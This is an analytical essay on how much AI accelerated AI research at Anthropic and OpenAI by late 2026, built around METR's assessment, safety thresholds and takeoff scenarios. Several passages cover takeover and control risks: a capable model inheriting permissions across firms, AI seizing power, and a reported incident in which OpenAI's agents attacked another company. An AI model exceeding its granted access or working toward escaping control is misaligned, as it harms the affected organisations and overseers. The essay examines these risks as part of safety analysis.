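Setting C to 8 and solving for u gives the results below. For σ = 1, they come from the simpler formula.

| Coding and other work | σ | How much faster people code | Share of time they now spend coding | Worker speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| In between | 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| Substitutes | 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

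The worker speed-up hardly changes across the three situations, even though they are very different. With complements, researchers shift most of their time away from coding, so AI must make coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code. With substitutes, they spend much more of their time on coding, which accounts for part of the eightfold increase, so AI has to make coding only about five times as fast.

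The eightfold figure also makes strong complementarity (low σ) implausible, unless researchers produce a lot of code they do not need. If every line of code needed a fixed amount of other work (σ = 0), useful code could at most double, by Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.2, coding would have to be about 1,000 times as fast for useful code to increase eightfold. At the other extreme, if coding could replace other work perfectly, the speed-up would be fourfold.

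The original share of time spent on coding matters more. With σ = 1, a researcher who spent a quarter of her time on coding gets a speed-up of 8^0.25, or about 1.7, while one who spent three-quarters gets 8^0.75, or about 4.8.

The most doubtful assumption is that a line of code is as useful as before. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the worker speed-up in the simple formula falls from 2.8 to 2. If half of the remaining code is tests and charts that nobody would have written by hand, the real increase is twofold and the speed-up is about 1.4. Much of the new code may also be for Anthropic's products and have little to do with research. But the calculation ignores any help AI gives with planning, reading and analysis, which would make the speed-up larger.

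Anthropic could narrow the range with data it already has. It could have a model delete as many lines as possible from samples of human-written and AI-written code without changing what the programs do. Comparing how much the model cut from each would show roughly how much of the eightfold increase is padding. Anthropic could also check how much time its researchers now spend coding, which would indicate whether the table's first row or its last is more realistic. Without such data, a worker speed-up of two or more is a reasonable guess, but the code figure alone cannot establish it.

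A worker speed-up of that size would not double the pace of progress, because research also depends on chips. One rough formula estimates the progress speed-up by raising the worker speed-up to the power of 0.55, assuming the supply of computing power grows no faster than it otherwise would. A worker speed-up of 2.8 then gives a progress speed-up of about 1.8, and doubling progress would take a worker speed-up of about 3.5. Anthropic's judgment in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace was therefore consistent with its code output rising rapidly at the time.

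### Thresholds in use

Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to the progress speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Before reaching it, Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists that year's update to the threshold among the company's policy changes.

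The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework combined several tests. A model reached the High level for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. This is essentially a worker speed-up. The Critical level required fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it either by a superhuman research agent, which is a test of what AI can do, or by progress of a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company could confirm this fivefold progress speed-up only after months of progress at that pace.

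METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, used a threefold rate in a pilot survey. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports the August 2025 results. Eight participants had experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten were "superforecasters" with outstanding records on general questions. They estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

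This is a very demanding standard because growth in effective compute compounds. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in six years, and matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

As in Davidson's report, effective compute combines training computation with the quality of the algorithms. To compare two models, the survey asked how much more computation developers would have needed to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. No single benchmark can compare models that differ so much, so the definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts who judge the models' economic value.

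| Probability of a threefold rate before 2029 (median) | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No further assumptions | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms people on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Evidence that AI could handle month-long projects brought the superforecasters' views close to the experts'. They would have learned little from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, since many already expected that by 2027. The AI experts thought a threefold rate would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

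The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey covered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median probabilities were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. A gap remained even under the assumption that AI progress became three or ten times as fast. People can therefore agree about a speed-up in AI progress and still disagree sharply about its strategic effect.

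METR calls the evidence only suggestive. There were only 18 participants, some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and some may have understood the questions differently. The threefold rate also includes faster progress from any cause, so a huge increase in spending on chips could contribute to it. Both groups considered that unlikely and thought the most likely source of acceleration was improvements made after a model's main training.

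### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Its case relied heavily on the claim that the model could not replace entry-level researchers, which it supported with a survey of staff who used the model. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate because the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of later evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

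METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A model that cannot replace any researcher might still make every researcher three times as productive. Someone who checked only whether AI could replace researchers would then be reassured while progress was accelerating.

Anthropic stated in its August report that its models had not reached the updated threshold. METR examined internal data and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. These judgments are compatible because the threshold is meant to give an early warning, which is useful only if it comes while the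 risk is still low.

On the same day, METR published a broader study of Anthropic's position in October. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

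Whether she is right depends partly on how much of the acceleration one attributes to AI. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that about 80% of it comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it only to 1.8. That is just below a doubling, but METR's range for the total acceleration is wide enough that the true figure could be well above or below 2.

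The speed-up also depends on the comparison period. Anthropic's staff already used some AI between March 2024 and October 2025, so their research went slightly faster than it would have without AI. Compared with research done without AI, the speed-up would be somewhat larger. A dispute about whether the figure is 1.8 or 2.1 can therefore come from the choice of baseline as much as from how fast the research went.

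The pilot survey's threefold standard is further from being met. It requires three times the earlier rate for two full years, whereas METR estimated about twice the earlier rate over one year at one company.

As of 5 November 2026, Anthropic had not declared its threshold crossed. Co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the same statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its own policy.

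Outsiders can check little of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too. He may be right, but anyone who wants to know whether AI caused the acceleration has to rely heavily on METR's judgement, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

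## How much AI contributed to AI research by late 2026

METR's study of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far by outsiders to find out how much AI speeds up research at a leading developer. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, headcounts, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, counts of merged code, and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews and met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers they believed knew most about measuring acceleration. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

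METR first estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, then judged how much of the change was due to AI. The public evidence for the first step is much better than for the second. The study was not an experiment, because no part of Anthropic went back to working without AI for comparison.

### How much faster the models improved

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the recent rate at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

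The estimate relies partly on unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. METR could place them on the same timeline as the released models because it knew when most of Anthropic's employees got access to them. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in Claude Haiku 5.5's system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

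| Source of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

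The 95% interval makes the main result look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index.

One of these assumptions is about how much harder the hard tasks are than the easy ones. Suppose three models, released a year apart, solve the easiest 50, 60 and 70 of the same 100 tasks. If each task is harder than the last by the same amount, progress was steady. If the steps in difficulty are twice as large after the 60th task, the models improved twice as much in the second year as in the first. METR tried different assumptions and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores cannot show which is right.

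The estimate of 1.4 raises a different problem. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so including them could distort the comparison.

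The index also covers only tasks with answers that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have accelerated as much. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

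Every estimate in the table is above 1, so Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has probably accelerated. It is less clear that the pace has doubled. Not everyone on METR's team thought so, and those who did were relying partly on evidence that Anthropic does not allow them to publish.

### Was it a late benefit from reasoning models?

Another reason AI companies could speed up in these years is that they began to train reasoning models in 2024. These models use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to get better at working through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

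The most serious published criticism of METR's attribution starts from this fact. Nostalgebraist made it in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that was still running when METR published its report. Progress at the frontier, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, became about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Most of that speedup came from OpenAI, and nobody credited it to coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's progress also became about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup could not also have come from reasoning models, a year later.

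This explanation only requires something to happen at Anthropic that had already happened at OpenAI. It could also explain why METR's estimate was lower when it included other developers, because some of them would already have been improving faster before October 2025. If AI assistance were enough to double the pace of progress, one might expect a second acceleration at OpenAI, which also uses AI heavily in its research.

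METR partly accepts this. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. For both to be true, the other factors must have faded while AI's contribution grew. In an invented example where the rate of progress is raised by 0.9 at both times, AI might have supplied 0.3 of that in late 2025 and 0.7 a year later, while other factors fell from 0.6 to 0.2. The benchmark trend would look like a straight line even though its main cause had changed.

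That is possible, since a new training method often helps less once researchers have made the easy improvements. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist could not see. But a single lasting improvement in training would also produce a straight line, so the public data do not favour METR's explanation. Another acceleration at either company would be much harder to explain by reasoning models alone.

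On LessWrong, dprkay suggests that Anthropic's scores may have jumped once when it introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than Opus, and that internal use of Mythos may then have sped up progress moderately. A trend line with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards fits the data quite well. If dprkay is right, some of what looks like faster progress is the effect of a bigger model. METR's results are evidence against a jump with no later acceleration, because the newest unreleased models continued the steeper trend.

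### How METR arrived at 80%

METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is a judgement, not a calculation from a model of Anthropic's research. METR expected that progress would not accelerate without a notable increase in some input, because discoveries get harder to make and progress depends on compute. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which left causes such as better algorithms, more staff and AI assistance.

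The interviews suggest how AI could be responsible for the speed-up. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff was already growing during the earlier period, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if the company hired faster than before or hired better people.

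According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. So the 80% figure is best read as a reasonable guess by people who saw more evidence than anyone else outside the company.

Plausible estimates of how much AI sped up progress vary widely. METR's central figures imply a speed-up of 1.8 times, or about 1.74 if the causes multiply instead of adding. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast and AI supplied half of the increase, the speed-up from AI is 1.15. If progress is three times as fast and AI supplied 80% of the increase, it is 2.6. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, but its evidence does not rule out Greenblatt's forecast.

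Almost all of AI's contribution seems to have come from helping people. METR reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed a detailed description of the data, estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress could have been especially useful for answering nostalgebraist. If efficiency had improved faster in both pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) and reinforcement learning, reasoning models would be a less convincing explanation.

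METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the following 12 months, and it concluded that the risk of even faster acceleration was significant. It was not confident in this assessment because its understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and other researchers cannot check whether it overlooked something.

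METR does not accept payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, although Anthropic provided free access to its models for this work. Bot Mutiny lists further concerns about the process. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR pointed out that it might lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

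Anthropic's internal estimate was similar to METR's. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than two, while in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. The agreement between METR and Anthropic adds little evidence, since both used the same company's data. McCandlish's promised analysis would be more useful if it included some of the withheld figures.

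### Twelve times as productive?

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of how much AI increased their own productivity. In October, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. (EconoTimes describes 12 as the highest estimate, not the average.) METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a person's productivity is different from the company's pace.

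Even if the twelvefold figure were exactly right, the poll would be compatible with very different rates of progress. In the earlier example of a 12-month research cycle with eight months of experiments, the four months of human work would shrink to ten days, and research would become only 1.44 times as fast. Under the rough formula that raises the worker speed-up to the power of 0.55, progress would be 3.9 times as fast.

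By the same formula, a progress speed-up of 1.8 would require a worker speed-up of about 2.9, a quarter of what the staff reported. This is close to the 2.8 implied by Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code under the simplest assumptions. Thomas Kwa of METR likewise concluded that coding agents alone more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers could do, if each line of code is as good as before. Kwa (2026) calls this a personal opinion that others at METR dispute. These calculations share some doubtful assumptions, but they make a worker speed-up of two or three more plausible than one of 12.

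People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

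The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because AI tools have improved greatly since early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and had results by February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. Both figures were probably too low, because some developers did not want to work without AI and so refused to take part or held back tasks. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helped most, and METR decided to change the design.

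Developers in the first trial thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce 12 to 8, not to 3, so much of the gap between the Slack polls and METR's estimate must have other causes, such as careless answers, work that would not have been worth doing by hand, and time spent waiting for experiments. The size of the error matters because the trial is often used to dismiss whatever AI users report about themselves. For example, a LessWrong user, wunan, cited it to doubt an earlier survey in which heavy users at Anthropic reported a median gain of two times and a mean of over three.

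Much of the work AI contributes may have little value. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that 27% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Some of these tasks may have been very useful, such as an extra experiment that revealed a mistake, while others may have been charts that were nice to have. Counting all of them as full productivity gains would overstate how much faster the research is going.

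### What the laboratories report about AI's share

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures on how much of the research AI does. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a few per cent before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026, but a person may still have decided what each program should do and whether it worked.

The share of research that Anthropic says Claude "leads" comes closer to measuring AI's independence. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still oversee Claude on these tasks. By contrast, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that engineers in the 2025 survey thought they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work, mainly tedious tasks. The two measures are too different to compare directly, and Anthropic used its own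 models to rate the tasks for the newer one.

A share of 26% is too small to account for METR's estimate by itself. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would become 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. For AI to make progress 1.8 times as fast, people would also have to do the remaining 74% about a third faster than before, which seems achievable with AI assistance. This fits what METR heard in interviews, that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people.

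The growth from under 1% to 26% in six months is more striking. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, extrapolating that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automate it by the end of that year. But this extrapolation rests on only six months of growth. The first quarter of the work is also probably the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so the last quarter could take much longer.

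OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September. It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI itself measured whether it had met the goal. Help Net Security (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

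Both companies have reasons to present these numbers favourably to investors and new staff, but also to understate them, because faster automation brings stricter safety commitments and more attention from governments. Without independent checks, it is hard to know which effect is stronger.

### Agents that could do the engineering but not the research

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI's independence more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents unpublished questions from two research projects connected with NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the answers, so the agents could not have learned them in training. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering, but the original researchers judged and rejected the results of both projects. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar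 outcome.

Two projects are a very small sample. An agent that produced acceptable research half of the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The judges had also worked on the same questions, so they may have been stricter than other reviewers about answers that differed from their own. Still, the study makes it unlikely that these models could reliably do good open-ended research in July 2026. If they had succeeded 80% of the time, they would have had only a 4% chance of failing twice in a row.

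This is consistent with METR's finding that AI had greatly sped up research at Anthropic. If the original researchers had used the same agents as assistants, they could have rejected a bad experimental design on the first day, asked for a better one, and still saved weeks of engineering.

Engineering is easier for AI partly because it is easier to check. If a program has to run twice as fast and give the same output, an agent can test each attempt and keep trying. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of the software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided they are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its writer still put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 slightly below 30%. That estimate would have been much higher if the writer thought huge software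 projects were the main obstacle to full automation.

Choosing what to research has no comparable test. A researcher who spends six months on a new training method may not learn whether it was a good choice until a large model is finished, and will never learn what the alternatives would have achieved. Cheaper experiments let a team try more ideas and rely less on judgement, but the extra ideas will usually be less promising than the first ones, so five times as many experiments will produce less than five times as much progress.

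By late 2026, AI was doing most of the programming at Anthropic, leading about a quarter of the research tasks there, and perhaps almost doubling the speed of progress, while people still made most of the important decisions. The twelvefold productivity gain is the only reported figure that is hard to reconcile with this, and it has the weakest evidence.

### Whether a takeoff would need this help

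If a fast takeoff now begins at Anthropic or OpenAI, AI will have helped with the research beforehand. By METR's central estimate, Anthropic is close to Christiano's milestone of AI doubling the speed of progress. Before February 2025, AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so Anthropic went from that level to roughly this milestone in about 20 months. Laboratories have had some time, but less than two years, to practise with weaker research systems.

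The evidence counts strongly against the possibility, which Yudkowsky left open in 2021, that AI would do very little AI research until just before a takeoff. It is weaker evidence on whether the rest of the process will be gradual. In Christiano's illustration, the next doubling of the pace took six months. METR's study covers too short a period to show whether Anthropic is on a similar path, and the strongest evidence about what might slow it down is redacted.

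METR's estimates also give a rough idea of how much later Anthropic would have reached its present position without AI's recent contribution. At the central estimate, progress in October 2026 was twice as fast as before, and would have been 1.2 times as fast without that contribution. Progress that takes 12 months at the faster rate would take 20 months at the slower one. The same progress would take less than 14 months under the low estimate (a 1.3-fold acceleration, with half of the increase due to AI) and about 26 months under the high estimate (a threefold acceleration, with 80% of the increase due to AI).

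These figures imply that each year of progress at the current pace would have taken two to 14 months longer without AI. They do not suggest that human researchers would have got stuck, so AI's help may have brought a takeoff closer without being necessary for it. Showing that AI's earlier help was necessary would require different evidence, such as an unavoidable problem that AI solved after human researchers had tried and failed for years. METR's study was not designed to look for such problems, and Anthropic's models progressed before October 2025, when AI contributed much less, which is a reason to doubt that they are common.

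## AI already deployed in companies and institutions

AI could change the course of a takeoff without having done any AI research. By the time a takeoff begins, AI systems may already be paying firms' invoices, answering patients' questions and maintaining banks' software. They would have access to people and systems they could later influence, and institutions would depend on them. Their failures would have given people some warning, and their customers would have paid for much of the research. The easiest way to see how much each effect matters is to imagine the same takeoff starting in a laboratory that has never sold anything.

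### Access and dependence

Suppose an accounting firm lets an AI assistant read its clients' records and, after a year without trouble, pay invoices of up to $1,000. The developer then replaces the model behind the assistant with a far more capable one, which keeps the permissions the firm granted based on the weaker model's behaviour. If thousands of organisations do this, a model could already have access to payments, records and software across the economy when a takeoff began. If little AI had been deployed, the model would have only the access its laboratory had given it. To get more, it would have to persuade people or break into their systems, and somebody might notice.

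How much protection this gives depends on how good the AI is at breaking in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. But using AI widely can also help defenders. While testing its own security with AI agents, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that popular web software relies on. Updated versions are now available. If nobody did such work before a takeoff, a very capable AI would find many more of these flaws unfixed.

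AI is harder to switch off once institutions depend on it. In a world with little deployed AI, a government order to halt the most capable systems for a month would set back research at a few laboratories by a month. If hospitals and tax offices relied on those systems, the order would disrupt their work too, so officials would hesitate to give it.

After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, then checked the remaining work case by case. OpenAI reported that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A country that wanted to do without AI for a month would probably find it much harder, because OpenAI controls its own computers and chose its own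 rules.

Dependence may still be worth the risk. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, an essay on how to prioritise work on AI, says the benefits of AI spreading before an intelligence explosion will probably outweigh the downsides. For example, it suggests AI tools could help governments make better decisions. It treats other effects as less certain, since AI could either produce misinformation or help people reason together. AI could also help more groups build biological weapons, or it could strengthen defences against them.

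This argument is about longer timelines, which give AI time to spread. A firm can give an AI agent access to its files in an afternoon, but a ministry may need years to learn when to trust AI's advice. If takeoff happens soon, the risks from access may come before most of the benefits.

### Warning and revenue

According to one AI safety researcher, early warnings would greatly change the work of reducing AI risk. If a takeoff comes suddenly, the danger that AI will seize power never becomes much more obvious than it already was, so most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, falls to people who were worried from the start. If AI is widely used for years first, many of the same problems appear in ordinary products, and companies assign far more researchers to them. The people who were worried early can do the most good by working out which problems companies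 will neglect and starting on those.

The researcher had changed their mind about which ideas would need such a head start. Some proposals for controlling advanced AI use AI systems to help people judge the answers of other AI systems. The researcher came to think that people who were used to asking AI for help would do simple versions of this anyway, and that safety researchers could add an understanding of where those methods would stop working.

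Critics argued that early failures might teach people less than this suggests, because companies fix the faults that customers notice, but other faults cost them nothing if nobody notices them or traces them to the AI. One critic gave the example of Facebook's newsfeed. Facebook had a reason to change how it chose posts when users disliked the ones chosen to attract clicks, but it had no such reason to correct effects that users could not see. The researcher replied that people would notice slight misalignment in systems they used a lot, and that small catastrophes would make the danger more obvious. Both could be right, because a visible failure can convince people that AI is dangerous without revealing the faults that would matter most in a takeoff.

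Another objection is that fixes for weak systems may not work on strong ones. The developers of a self-driving car might add many small corrections, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs, and none would help control an AI that does research. Some work also takes years however many people do it. Every group with enough computing power to build dangerous AI has to understand the safety methods and apply them, and scientific ideas have sometimes taken decades to gain general acceptance.

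Even so, the world with little deployed AI would be worse off in this respect. Safety researchers there would have only theory and laboratory tests to learn from and would have more trouble convincing others to take part.

Deployment also brings in revenue. Todd (2026) points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this pays for more computing power. Without customers, laboratories would have to raise all their money from investors or governments, and would probably have far fewer chips. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many AI researchers, so a takeoff that began with the same algorithms would probably be slower.

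Revenue also makes it more costly to stop. KSL reports that Anthropic planned to go public in November 2026, in what could be the largest public offering ever. If a public company paused its research for six months, it would have to explain to its shareholders why its rivals had caught up.

### Is the world already transformed?

Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the world before extremely powerful AI arrived. He thought that before AI could make the economy grow by 100% in a year, there would be AI that could make it grow by perhaps 50%, probably years earlier. Takeoff counts as slow by his definition if world output doubles in four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year, before it doubles in one. World output has been growing by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so by this standard AI has not yet transformed the world.

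In an online discussion eight years after Christiano's essay, one comment doubted that takeoff had even started, since AI had had no visible effect on world output. Another participant answered that AI's abilities had turned out more uneven than people expected. Developers had not built human-level AI, but they had built systems that are better than most people in some areas and that already speed up programming and mathematics. On this view, takeoff has begun, but under conditions quite different from the ones people used to model. A further reply disputed that the difference mattered, because Christiano's argument was largely about AI's effect on society. Anyone who thinks that takeoff has already begun, or that very powerful AI will arrive soon, is therefore describing what Christiano would have called a fast takeoff. (The writer of that reply expected neither.)

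AI's uneven abilities explain how Christiano's forecast could fail, but they are not a defense of it. His test measures output, and uneven abilities have not made output grow any faster. Unevenness is more convincing as a criticism of the test, since AI could become very good at research while still poor at most other jobs.

The number of people or firms that use AI is a poor measure of how much they use it, since a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or AI agents run its warehouse. Revenue is a better guide because it shows how much customers will pay. According to Todd's figures, which leave out Google's Gemini, the leading developers' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 he covered, it grew at a rate of eightfold a year.

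In the simple model, AI output adds to human output. Suppose AI output keeps growing at one of Todd's rates, and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, until total output doubles within a single year. Takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition only if total output also at least doubled in the four years before that year.

| Yearly growth in AI output | Year with this revenue growth | Rise in total output over the four years before | Takeoff |
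|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 2024 | 102% | Slow, but only just |
| 4.7-fold | 2025 | 53% | Fast |
| 8-fold | 2026, annualised | 31% | Fast |

If revenue is a fair guide to AI output, AI has gone from growing just slowly enough for a slow takeoff to growing much too quickly for one. Todd notes that revenue may understate the value of AI because competition from open models keeps prices down. But that would not change the table if revenue understated the value by the same proportion over time.

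The increase in the growth rate may be less significant than it looks. Todd explains that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. Suppose one company earns $8 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $2 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

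Eightfold annual growth cannot last long either. Revenue that started at $100 billion a year would pass present world output in the fourth year. Whether takeoff counts as slow therefore depends on how soon and how far growth slows. If AI revenue slowed to doubling each year while it was still a small part of the economy, world output could easily double over a four-year period before it doubled in a single year.

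### Why output statistics can miss AI's effects

AI can greatly increase research output inside laboratories while barely affecting economic statistics, partly because laboratories employ so few people. If AI doubled the research output of 10,000 people at the leading developers, and the extra work were worth $1 million per person each year, the gain would be $10 billion a year, or about 0.01% of world output. Yet these people's work largely determines how soon the next generation of AI arrives.

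Economic statistics also mostly record what people buy and sell, and a laboratory does not sell the AI it keeps for its own research. The Indian Express reports that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic comes from unreleased models the company has been building over the past six months. No customer pays to use those models, so their benefit to Anthropic's research does not appear in its revenue until the research leads to a product.

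Firms that buy AI may not get more done at first. They have to train their staff, reorganise their work and abandon some projects that fail. Most of this effort does not count as output, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. One forecaster argues that people may lose the ability to prevent an AI catastrophe before economic growth speeds up. If so, a government that waited for the growth figures to change would act too late.

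### Did the failures of 2026 serve as a warning?

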